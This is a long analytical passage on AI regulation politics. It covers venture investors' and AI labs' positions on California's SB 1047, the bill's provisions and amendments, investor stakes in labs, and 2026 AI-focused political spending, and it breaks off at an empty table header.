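Point Nine published a reply to Andreessen's essay a week later. The firm shared his hopes for AI in education and health care and was investing in both, so its financial interest resembled his. Yet it found his essay "riddled with ad hominem arguments" and thought that investors must take AI risk seriously. That two firms with similar interests reached opposite conclusions about the danger suggests that financial interest alone doesn't explain either belief. Point Nine did not endorse any particular law, however, so disagreeing with Andreessen posed little risk to its investments.

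In November 2023, more than thirty venture firms, including General Catalyst, signed voluntary commitments on responsible AI drafted by the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs. They promised to encourage their startups to assess risks, test their products and be open about how they work. These promises have no legal force, and investors might sign them because they want safer products or because they hope to make a law seem unnecessary. Still, the signers were willing to ask startups to do some of the work that opponents of regulation call a burden.

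A few investors argued for slowing AI development. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The next month, Ian Hogarth, who had invested in dozens of AI startups, wrote in the *Financial Times* that companies should slow the race toward what he called God-like AI. Both seemed to be arguing against their own financial interests, though this is less certain for Tallinn, because Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time and a pause might have helped it catch up.

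Other disagreements between investors match their financial interests more closely. In March 2024, Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI in 2019, argued with Andreessen on social media about open-source AI and asked whether he would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Khosla's position suited OpenAI, which keeps the weights of its best models private. Andreessen's suited Mistral, which his firm had backed and which publishes the weights of many of its models.

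### The firm's position in 2026

In January 2026, a16z reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a conversation from October 2023. In a16z's podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Perault, Ramaswamy and Casado (2026) restate the case for regulating how AI is used. They argue that policymakers should wait to regulate its development until they better understand its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with a search engine or other software. They also argue that the definition of AI keeps changing, that developers will find loopholes, and that legal uncertainty already discourages companies from releasing open models.

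This argument is more modest than the one about category errors, because it allows that evidence of danger could justify rules on development. But if the first clear sign of a new risk is a serious accident, waiting for evidence could mean regulating too late to prevent the harm.

More recently, in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (April 2026), Andreessen argues that utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast, given the messy reality of eight billion people. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that any slowdown is a form of murder. If hospitals and governments will take years to adopt AI anyway, delaying a model's release by a few months probably causes fewer deaths than that claim implies.

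Marc Andreessen published an article in June, as the US government was tightening its controls on frontier models. According to *A16z’s Marc Andreessen Defends Targeted AI Regulation* (2026), he rejected complex procedures, layers of compliance and precautionary rules, but distinguished them from narrower regulation aimed at safety and trust. His firm, a16z, had been saying for some time that it did not oppose all regulation. How much he concedes depends on whether a narrow safety rule could require anything of developers before they release a model.

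OpenAI's September proposal for mandatory testing at a handful of frontier labs would spare nearly all of the venture firm's startups, but Perault's objection to rules that cover only a few companies would apply directly to it. The limits on capability that Altman and Brockman proposed in November are even closer to what Andreessen warned about in a 2023 essay, because a few leading labs would agree on them and open-weight developers could lose the most. One of OpenAI's stated reasons for wanting shared limits is the risk of losing control of AI, which Andreessen dismissed in that essay as "a superstitious handwave".

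## California's SB 1047 as a test of the interests

In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) campaigned against the bill, arguing that it would hurt startups and benefit large technology companies. But OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it, even though they should have benefited if a16z was right.

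### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), had been amended eight times by July 3, which partly explains why people on both sides described provisions that were no longer in it.

The July 3 text applied to a newly trained model only if the training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Salaries and data did not count toward the $100 million. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on new data, could also bring a company under the bill, but only if the company started from a covered model and used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Below that amount, the result was a "covered model derivative",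 and the original developer remained responsible for guarding against its misuse.

Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan that included tests for dangerous abilities. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Later duties included yearly reviews, outside audits, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

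Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes an AI committed with little human supervision. Harm from information that people could find elsewhere did not count.

The bill also required data center operators to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. It protected employees who reported dangers, and legislators expanded those protections after workers at Google and OpenAI published a letter about the risks of AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

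SB 1047 did not require an agency to approve a model before its release, so it was not a licensing regime. The fight over it shows what investors and labs thought of binding safety duties, audits and liability, but not how they would have reacted to a licensing requirement.

SB 1047 did not exempt open-weight models. Their developers would have found it especially hard to meet the requirement that safeguards work in derivatives as well as in the original model. A developer that published its weights would have been responsible for what others did to the model, unless they spent enough on fine-tuning to become developers themselves.

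### What the August amendments changed

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made a long list of changes. Its main request was to stop the state from penalizing companies for inadequate safety plans before any harm occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so companies should write their own plans and face liability if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe.

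The committee adopted many of these changes in August. The right-hand column below describes the final text, which the California Legislature passed on August 28 and 29.

| Provision | Text of July 3 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| New models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million | Same |
| Fine-tuned models covered | At least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Same, and more than $10 million |
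| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Safety plan | Filed with a new Frontier Model Division | Published with redactions; no such division |
| Yearly statement of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | Sent to the attorney general, with no mention of perjury |
| Shutdown duty | Covered models, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
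| Penalty of up to 10% of computing cost, then 30% | For any violation | Only after harm or theft, or for an imminent threat to public safety |
| Court orders to comply | Only after harm or theft, or for an imminent threat | No such condition |
| Public, uniform prices for access to models and data centers | Required | Removed |
| Yearly outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The amendments made these penalties much harder to impose, but audits would have started two years sooner, and the attorney general could have sought a court order before anyone was hurt.

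According to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and 'water down' California's AI regulation*, some industry experts complained that technology companies had weakened the bill. Anthropic had a financial interest in lower penalties, but most of its requests would also have helped its competitors, and the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning protected smaller companies. Anthropic also wanted state officials to be able to raise the thresholds for covered models, which would have let them exempt more models.

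The pricing rule is a better example of a change that favored a lab over its customers. It would have required Anthropic to publish a uniform price schedule, which could have protected startups from a supplier that gave their larger competitors better terms. Anthropic correctly said the rule was irrelevant to catastrophic risk, and legislators dropped it. Andreessen Horowitz did not mention the rule in its long letter about the bill's effects on startups.

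### Andreessen Horowitz against Wiener

In a July 1 letter, Wiener (2024) accused Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises very young startups, of misrepresenting his bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 in a letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The firm disclosed that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies. The July 3 amendments had left most of the disputed points unchanged.

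**Startups.** Wiener wrote that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". Ramaswamy answered that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million. He cited the many startups that had raised more than that from investors, but a company can spend $100 million on staff and several smaller models without training any one model that costs close to that much. His claim also conflicts with figures from NVCA (2024), the venture industry's trade association, which counted more than 4,200 California AI startups that had raised $159 billion since 2020, or about $38 million each. That average includes the few richest companies, so a typical startup had raised even less.

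Ramaswamy was right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. But if 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> cost about $30 million, which few startups could have afforded in 2024. The omission would have mattered more as computing became cheaper, and the $10 million minimum later corrected it.

Ramaswamy was wrong that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The bill defined a developer as someone who trained or fine-tuned a model above the thresholds. A startup that made small changes created a derivative, for which the original developer was responsible. Ramaswamy also counted three existing models above 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and predicted that the number of covered models would soon triple, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The threshold for new models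 was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had reached it.

Ramaswamy cited a figure showing that training computation was then growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the largest models would have grown from 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to 10<sup>26</sup> in about ten months. He compared the threshold to 1990s export controls that would have treated a modern smartphone as a supercomputer. But those controls measured only speed, whereas SB 1047 also had a cost threshold that rose with inflation. If computing became ten times cheaper, a training run that had cost $100 million would cost $10 million, and the bill would no longer cover a new model of that size.

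Neither letter was quite right about startups, partly because the writers used the word differently. Wiener meant small companies, which the bill almost entirely spared. Venture firms also use the word for young companies with a lot of money, and the bill did not exempt a new company that spent $100 million on a training run. Such companies are rare, but a fund may earn most of its profit from one of them.

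**Perjury.** Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. Wiener called this false because perjury requires knowingly lying. Ramaswamy conceded that Wiener was generally right, but argued that executives would have to swear to uncertain predictions about risk and might face prosecution for leaving something out. An honest mistake would not have been perjury, though some executives might still have hired more lawyers and listed every danger they could think of.

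Ramaswamy also objected that developers would have to certify risks before their products went on sale. But the July text gave developers until 30 days after release to submit the first certification. *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an a16z article from June (Midha, 2024), had described certification before training, and the firm seems not to have fully updated its argument. The August amendments removed the perjury provision, though the bill still prohibited false statements about safety plans.

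**Civil liability.** Both the version of the bill in print when Wiener wrote and the July 3 version let the attorney general seek a penalty for any violation, as Ramaswamy said and Anthropic had also pointed out. Wiener was wrong to write that the attorney general could sue only if a developer failed to take precautions and a catastrophe followed. The final bill, amended in August, was closer to his description, but theft or modest property damage could still be enough for a penalty.

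Ramaswamy warned that the state could order a company to shut down or delete its model. He exaggerated the consequences by not mentioning that a court could do so only after harm or theft, or for an imminent threat. He also argued that the bill was unnecessary because creating bioweapons and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes. Those laws punish the attacker, while SB 1047 would have required the developer to take steps to prevent the attack. In reply to similar arguments, Wiener said that injured people could already sue developers under ordinary tort law. That is true, but the bill would still have added a new penalty payable to the state.

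**Shutdown.** According to Wiener, developers needed to be able to shut down only the models in their possession. Ramaswamy pointed out that in the July text the word "controlled" applied to derivatives but not to covered models. Developers would therefore have needed to be able to shut down even covered models outside their control, which would have been impossible once people had downloaded them. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* had raised the same problem with an earlier version.

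The July text also classified an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so a court might have decided that downloaded copies were exempt. Wiener's reading was plausible, but developers could not safely rely on it until the August amendments added the missing words and settled the matter in his favor. Ramaswamy also claimed that companies would have to build a shutdown system into every model because they could not know beforehand which ones the bill would cover. That claim was much weaker, since a company can usually tell in advance whether it will spend $100 million on computing.

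Wiener wrote that the bill protected open-source development, citing an advisory council and a seat on the board that would oversee the new regulator. Ramaswamy correctly answered that neither was a legal protection. But he had little basis for saying that the council's guidelines could only add to the burden on open-source developers. The bill directed the council to write guidelines for models that could not cause critical harm and to advise the legislature on incentives such as tax credits.

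The duty to guard against dangerous derivatives was a larger problem for open-weight developers, and the August amendments reduced this problem but did not remove it. Developers would have had to take reasonable care, and good safety plans would have counted in their favor. But a court could still have found it careless to publish a dangerous model's weights, because anyone could remove its safeguards. Investors in startups that relied on open-weight models had good reason to worry about this, even if the bill did not cover those startups.

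The firm's misreadings mostly made the bill look broader than it was, and Wiener's made it look narrower. Sincere advocates make such mistakes as easily as cynical ones, so the errors are poor evidence of what either side believed.

### The investors' wider campaign

About 140 AI startups signed the Y Combinator letter, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. They argued that the law should hold people who misuse AI responsible rather than its developers, which is a16z's principle of regulating use instead of development. Few of the signers could have been spending $100 million to train a model, so most had more reason to worry about the bill's effect on the companies that supplied their models than on themselves. Some may also have signed because they believed they could go to jail under the bill.

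In its August 6 letter, the National Venture Capital Association objected that developers would have to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. That wording came from an earlier version of the bill, such as the June 5 text, and had since been removed. The letter's description of the proposed regulator and its quotation on penalties were also out of date. The association's more general objections still applied. It feared conflicting state and federal rules, and it argued that compliance burdens small teams more than large ones.

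Andreessen Horowitz used a website, stopsb1047.com, to give voters a form letter to send to legislators. The site claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. That claim is hard to reconcile with a bill that applied to no model then on the market, although one could argue that the burden would grow as models did. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a critical account of the campaign, reports that the firm also hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

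Wiener complained in July that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal to improve the bill. Ramaswamy's August letter listed seven objections but offered no replacement wording. By then, Anthropic had proposed a specific minimum cost for fine-tuning, the change one might expect a firm worried about small startups to request. Andreessen Horowitz may have seen no point in proposing amendments because it objected to regulating model development at all. If so, the bill's effect on small startups was not the firm's main reason for opposing it.

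### Who took which side

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave their views on the amended bill on August 21. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter to Wiener, mainly because it thought the federal government should handle risks to national security. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain of this.

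Meta objected to the bill's effect on open models. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill would "make the AI ecosystem less safe" and endanger models that startups relied on, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Google also wrote to lawmakers to object.

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote on August 26 that California should probably pass the bill. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign it.

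| Group | Position | Stated reason or earlier view |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Harm to startups and open models; existing laws already cover the dangers |
| Y Combinator | Opposed | People who misuse AI should be responsible, not its developers |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Frontier models need federal rules |
| Google | Opposed | Had said in 2023 that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own fields |
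| Meta | Opposed | Harm to open models; standards that did not exist; conflicting state rules |
| Microsoft | No prominent public position | Had endorsed licenses for the most capable models in 2023 |
| Anthropic, July | Support only if amended | Good aims, but too much enforcement before any harm |
| Anthropic, August | Cautiously favorable | Benefits probably greater than costs |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Favorable | Society should regulate AI like other products that may endanger the public |
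| More than 100 current and former lab employees | In favor | The most powerful models may soon pose severe risks |

### What self-interest predicted

Three of the biggest supposed beneficiaries of SB 1047 opposed it, and Anthropic supported it only weakly, after helping to make it less strict. Ramaswamy wrote that the bill's compliance duties would handicap entrepreneurs and open-source projects "to the benefit of big tech". If the bill would have protected incumbents from startups, most incumbents should have supported it.

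OpenAI's opposition is particularly hard to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. OpenAI kept the weights of its best models private, so the duty to guard against dangerous derivatives would have burdened it less than Meta. A company that wanted to use regulation against its competitors might have accepted some new paperwork for that advantage.

A more careful account of the labs' finances does predict their opposition. SB 1047 exempted nearly every small company, so the labs would have paid for audits and faced new liability without gaining those companies' customers. In the earlier licensing example, the exemption for small developers turned the lab's $10 million gain into a $20 million loss. But if self-interest explains the labs' opposition in this way, a16z's claim that the bill would have benefited them can't also be true.

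The labs might instead have opposed a state law because they hoped for a federal one that would protect them better. Some evidence on this comes from OpenAI's letter, which named three bills in Congress that the company had endorsed. One backed the new US AI Safety Institute, another expanded access to resources for AI research, and the third funded AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have placed a safety duty on the company or kept anyone out of the market. OpenAI also supported President Biden's executive order, which required developers to report safety test results to the government, but that was a lighter burden than SB 1047.

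OpenAI therefore seems to have preferred federal rules partly because they were weaker, or at least likely to stay weaker for a while. That is a financial motive, similar to the one critics attribute to venture investors. OpenAI could also have sincerely thought that a state attorney general was the wrong official to judge the risk of biological weapons. Altman's 2023 request that Congress create a federal license lends this some support, since the license would have been stricter than Wiener's bill. By March 2025, however, the company was offering voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from state laws, which better fits a wish for lighter rules.

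There is no evidence that the labs privately hoped the bill would pass while opposing it in public. If both support and opposition show that a company wants protection from competitors, nothing the company does could count against the theory.

Venture investors opposed SB 1047, as a simple theory of their interests predicts, but small startups' compliance costs don't explain how hard the investors fought it. The bill covered very few of their companies, and the August amendments addressed many of the specific complaints in Ramaswamy's letter. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it anyway. Its financial interest lay more in the supply of open-weight models and in the rare startup that might grow large enough to be covered. The firm also believed that governments should not regulate model development, which would have led it to the same position, so it is impossible to tell from its opposition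 whether financial interest or belief mattered more.

Anthropic's position is the hardest to explain by money alone. The company would have had to comply with the bill, and legislators rejected some of the changes it requested. For example, they kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where Anthropic had asked for 15 days. Anthropic still told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

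Anthropic could also have expected some commercial advantage. It already had a safety plan, and it pointed out that some companies had none and others were vague about theirs. Under the final text, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared the developer's plan with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A company with a good plan would have been safer in court, while competitors might have had to spend money to match it. But OpenAI and Google also had safety plans, yet opposed the bill, so already having one did not by itself determine a company's position.

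Musk's support also seems to have gone against his financial interest, since xAI was training large models and would have had to comply. The bill would also have burdened OpenAI, with which he had a long-running quarrel, and he might have welcomed that. The employees had even less to gain, since many probably owned shares in companies that would have borne the costs, although the bill also offered them whistleblower protection. Their letter does not show what most lab employees thought, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign it.

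### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

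Investors complained that the bill would reach too many companies, while Newsom objected that it would miss some dangerous models. A new bill that fully met his objection might have covered small companies with specialized models, which would have been worse for most venture portfolios than SB 1047. Investors could still agree with him that a rule should depend on how people use AI. The venture capital association had also asked legislators to concentrate on high-risk applications.

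Newsom did not accept the investors' broader case. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also did not adopt OpenAI's main argument, because he thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's reasoning had weaknesses. He wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, but the bill's duties concerned catastrophic harm and fell on the developer, not on each ordinary use. The blogger TheZvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that limits on use would be unenforceable if companies could first develop dangerous systems without precautions. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, that is a reason to regulate them too, though it may also be a reason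 to doubt that anyone knows where to set the threshold.

The investors may have helped to defeat the bill even though Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. He had also heard from the labs and from members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, who had urged him to veto it. A veto message gives the reasons a governor is willing to state publicly, so it is weak evidence of which group persuaded him.

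On the day of the veto, Newsom said he had recruited experts to help the state develop a new approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure. When Anthropic endorsed it, the company criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had been one of the bill's most forceful opponents. That December he said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate over AI regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation*). His firm had done as much as anyone to put them in that position, and it stayed in the debate. Casado was still making the firm's case on its podcast in 2026.

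## Investors who own shares in the labs, and labs that campaign with investors

Several of the largest venture firms own shares in leading labs, so a rule that protects the labs can make money for investors it supposedly hurts. In the 2026 midterm elections, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the president of OpenAI funded the same campaign network, while Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit on the opposing side.

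### Which venture firms own parts of which labs

When Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wrote to Scott Wiener about SB 1047 in August 2024, it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers. It called itself a leading investor in startups and open-source developers. That summer, Transformer pointed out that a16z and Y Combinator, which both claimed to speak for small companies, owned stakes in OpenAI.

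The letter treats OpenAI as a startup. It argues that even well-funded AI startups have little money left for lawyers after paying for computing, and cites a news report that OpenAI might lose $5 billion that year. If a16z did not count OpenAI among the "big tech" companies it expected SB 1047 to help, then OpenAI's opposition to the bill doesn't contradict the firm's argument, though Google's and Meta's opposition still does.

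The table shows some of the larger venture investments in leading and newer labs. Most entries come from the labs' funding announcements and from press reports at the time. The unsigned online database *Andreessen Horowitz*, a weak source by itself, also lists xAI and Mistral among the firm's investments.

| Lab | Venture firm | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Khosla Ventures | Invested in 2019 |
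| OpenAI | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Held stakes by mid-2024 |
| OpenAI | Thrive Capital | Led a $6.6 billion round in October 2024 |
| Anthropic | Spark Capital | Led a $450 million round in May 2023 |
| Anthropic | Lightspeed | Led a $3.5 billion round in March 2025 |
| xAI | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital | Joined a $6 billion round in May 2024 |
| Mistral | Lightspeed | Led the first round in June 2023 |
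| Mistral | Andreessen Horowitz | Led a round in December 2023 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, SV Angel | Joined a $1 billion round in September 2024 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Andreessen Horowitz | Led a $2 billion round in July 2025 |

Venture firms rarely publish how much of a lab they own, and some of the firms in the table may have since sold shares. Still, the table shows that investors and labs are not separate groups. Andreessen Horowitz is listed as an investor in every lab in the table except Anthropic.

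The last two labs, both founded by former OpenAI leaders, raised billions before they had a product on sale. The threshold that a16z's head of AI policy prefers, which is based on market presence, would exempt well-financed startups like these.

### How one stake can outweigh a hundred

Suppose a fund has $600 million in one lab and $4 million in each of 100 startups. A new licensing law raises the lab's value by 5% and lowers each startup's by 10%. The fund gains $30 million on the lab and loses $40 million on the startups. If the startups lose only 5%, the fund gains $10 million overall, although 100 of its 101 companies lose value.

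In general, let w be the lab's share of the fund's value, g the percentage the lab gains, and l the percentage the startups lose. The fund profits from the law if

w × g > (1 − w) × l, or equivalently w > l / (g + l).

If a law raises the lab's value by 5% and lowers the value of the fund's other companies by 10%, the fund gains only if the lab makes up more than two-thirds of it. If the other companies lose only 1%, a share of about 17% is enough. A partner at such a firm could truthfully tell a legislator that the law would hurt nearly every company she backs, and still earn more if it passed.

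A large venture firm usually runs several funds at once, often one for young startups and another for late investments in big companies. Partners generally earn carried interest, a share of the profits, fund by fund. The same law might therefore raise the earnings of partners who invested in a lab and lower those of colleagues who invested in startups, and the firm's public position would depend partly on which group has more say.

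A stake in OpenAI gives an investor one more reason to oppose a law that burdens the lab and exempts small companies, as SB 1047 mostly did. Andreessen Horowitz's shares in OpenAI and its investments in open-weight developers both gave it reason to fight the bill, so the firm's opposition isn't evidence of which mattered more. No public information shows whether its OpenAI stake was big enough to matter. A licensing law that clearly helped OpenAI and hurt startups would be a better test, but Congress has never come close to passing one.

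### What a stock market listing changes

Until a lab is listed or sold, a venture fund can't easily turn its shares in the lab into cash. As a listing approaches, the fund has more to lose from any event that would lower the price or postpone the sale. A sudden government order would do both. The export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 came five months before its shares began trading.

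An upcoming sale also affects how much a fund values protection from competitors. Suppose a license costs a lab $500 million this year and, by keeping newcomers out, earns it $200 million a year from the fourth year to the tenth. Someone who owns the whole lab for all ten years gains $900 million, ignoring interest. A fund that has to sell next year gains only if buyers expect those later profits and pay for them now. Its partners would reasonably care more about buyers' opinion of a rule than about its eventual effects.

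Early shareholders usually agree not to sell for about six months after a listing. Once a fund sells its shares or distributes them to its limited partners, it no longer has a mixed interest. If its other AI holdings are startups, it again stands to lose when regulation favors incumbents. Anthropic's early venture backers may reach that position in 2027. The pension funds and ordinary savers who buy the shares will then benefit from any protection Anthropic has from competitors.

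### What Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz agreed

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of a16z signed a joint statement with Satya Nadella and Brad Smith of Microsoft, a company that a16z would normally count as an incumbent. They signed it on November 1, 2024, two months after the California Legislature passed SB 1047 and four days before the presidential election. They wrote that their companies "might not agree on everything" but left out their disagreements.

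The four men wanted laws to focus on people who misuse AI, which is close to a16z's principle of regulating use instead of development. They wanted laws to take effect only if the benefits exceed the costs, including the cost of paperwork to startups. They also wanted a legal framework that protects open-source AI, and they asked governments to publish more data for training models, buy more technology from startups, and pay for training in digital skills.

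Microsoft seems to have conceded more on policy. In 2023 it endorsed licensing, which the statement doesn't mention, and requiring a license to develop a model is hard to reconcile with a rule aimed at misuse. But Microsoft did not expressly withdraw its proposal, and by late 2024 nobody in Washington was about to adopt it. The request that government buy more from startups might reduce Microsoft's sales somewhat, since the company is a large government supplier.

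Microsoft rents out computers, and it can charge for them whether the customer runs OpenAI's model or one downloaded for free. Its statement with A16z asks regulators to let providers offer both kinds of model. This business makes the statement's support for open-source AI less surprising than Neowin's *Microsoft and A16z offer policy ideas for AI startups* suggested. The article called it surprising because Microsoft was so close to OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed. OpenAI (2026) dates that partnership to 2019.

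a16z's main concession in the joint statement with Microsoft was to drop the complaint, made four months earlier in its Little Tech agenda, that incumbents were using government against startups. The statement describes Microsoft's data centers as investments that "only a Big Tech company with our scope and size can afford" and as a platform for startups to build on. It asks regulators not to favor any one platform, but it proposes no limits on what a cloud company may charge startups or on its freedom to compete with them. A founder who is backed by a16z and rents from Microsoft might have wanted the firm to raise both issues.

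Neither side had to give up anything on copyright. The statement defends a "right to learn", under which developers could train models on protected works much as people learn from reading them. The New York Times was then suing Microsoft for copyright infringement, and a16z owned shares in developers that needed the same material. A rule that makes training data expensive hurts large and small developers alike, so companies that might disagree about licensing AI developers oppose it together.

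### The founders' money and OpenAI's president

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 as the center of a $100 million network, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025). One affiliate, Think Big, works in Democratic races, and another, American Mission, works in Republican ones. The organizers copied this design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political network, and hired one of its strategists, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. They mainly want a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws.

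Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and again in February 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. The four supplied $75 million of the $75.54 million that the main committee had raised by March 31, 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The two venture investors gave two-thirds of the total. The gifts were personal, and Transformer cautions that employees' donations may not reflect their company's preferences, though this caution applies less to a founder or a president than to a software engineer.

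In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By July, federal filings still showed only the original $75 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. Some of the difference may be pledges, and some may be in Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

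### Anthropic's money and its restriction

Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It has a Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, and a Republican one, Defending Our Values, each led by a former member of Congress from that party. A nonprofit, Public First Action, backs all three committees.

Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) confirmed in July that both gifts were only for public education and policy work. News outlets had at first reported that the money would pay for campaign advertising, but Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* corrected them. Even with this restriction, the gifts could support campaigns indirectly, because any donors who would otherwise have paid for the education work could pay for campaigns instead.

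Nobody outside the group can check how much of that happened. According to the donor lists that Transformer compiles, the three committees had raised about $29.7 million by the end of September, not counting transfers among themselves. About $24.3 million of it came from Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to reveal who gave it that money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* objects that such transfers defeat the purpose of the law, which makes super PACs name their donors. The same objection applies to Build American AI.

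Citation Needed's *Public First* says that Anthropic is the network's main funder, which may be an overstatement. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group told reporters on June 30 it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic had disclosed giving $20 million by then. Transformer's *Anthropic* also counts $5.29 million in personal political donations from Anthropic employees by mid-October, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Public First.

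Critics suspect that Anthropic supports policies that would help its business. When it made the first gift, Anthropic denied this and added that transparency rules should apply only to the developers of the most powerful models. In July it went beyond transparency and called for mandatory tests, independent evaluation, civil penalties, and eventually a way for governments "to slow or block" the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. This power would be weaker than a licensing requirement, because developers could release their models unless officials intervened. Still, it was an odd request to make for commercial reasons three weeks after the government had let Anthropic resume selling two models.

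The critics have a better case on two other requests in the same announcement. Anthropic wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Both would hold back Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic, some of which publish open-weight models that American startups use. Both measures have serious security arguments in their favor, but they would also raise rivals' costs without adding much to Anthropic's own.

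### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks spent more on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District than on any other race. One candidate was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and co-author of the state's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

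Bores finished second in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's donors did not get a congressman who shared their views. They may have wanted mainly to show other state legislators that backing a bill like the RAISE Act could hurt them politically. Public First outspent its opponent almost two to one and lost, but it said in the Axios report that it had raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which it attributed to a backlash against the industry's spending.

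The race also put OpenAI in an awkward position. In September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company had supported the RAISE Act. Three months earlier, a committee that got a third of its money from OpenAI's president and his wife had spent money to keep one of the act's authors out of Congress.

### What the networks spent and won

The totals depend on who counts and when. Citation Needed and Transformer both use Federal Election Commission filings, mostly reports of independent expenditures, which are payments made for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses Transformer's figures, and Stan uses Citation Needed's overall total.

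| What the figure covers | Amount | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
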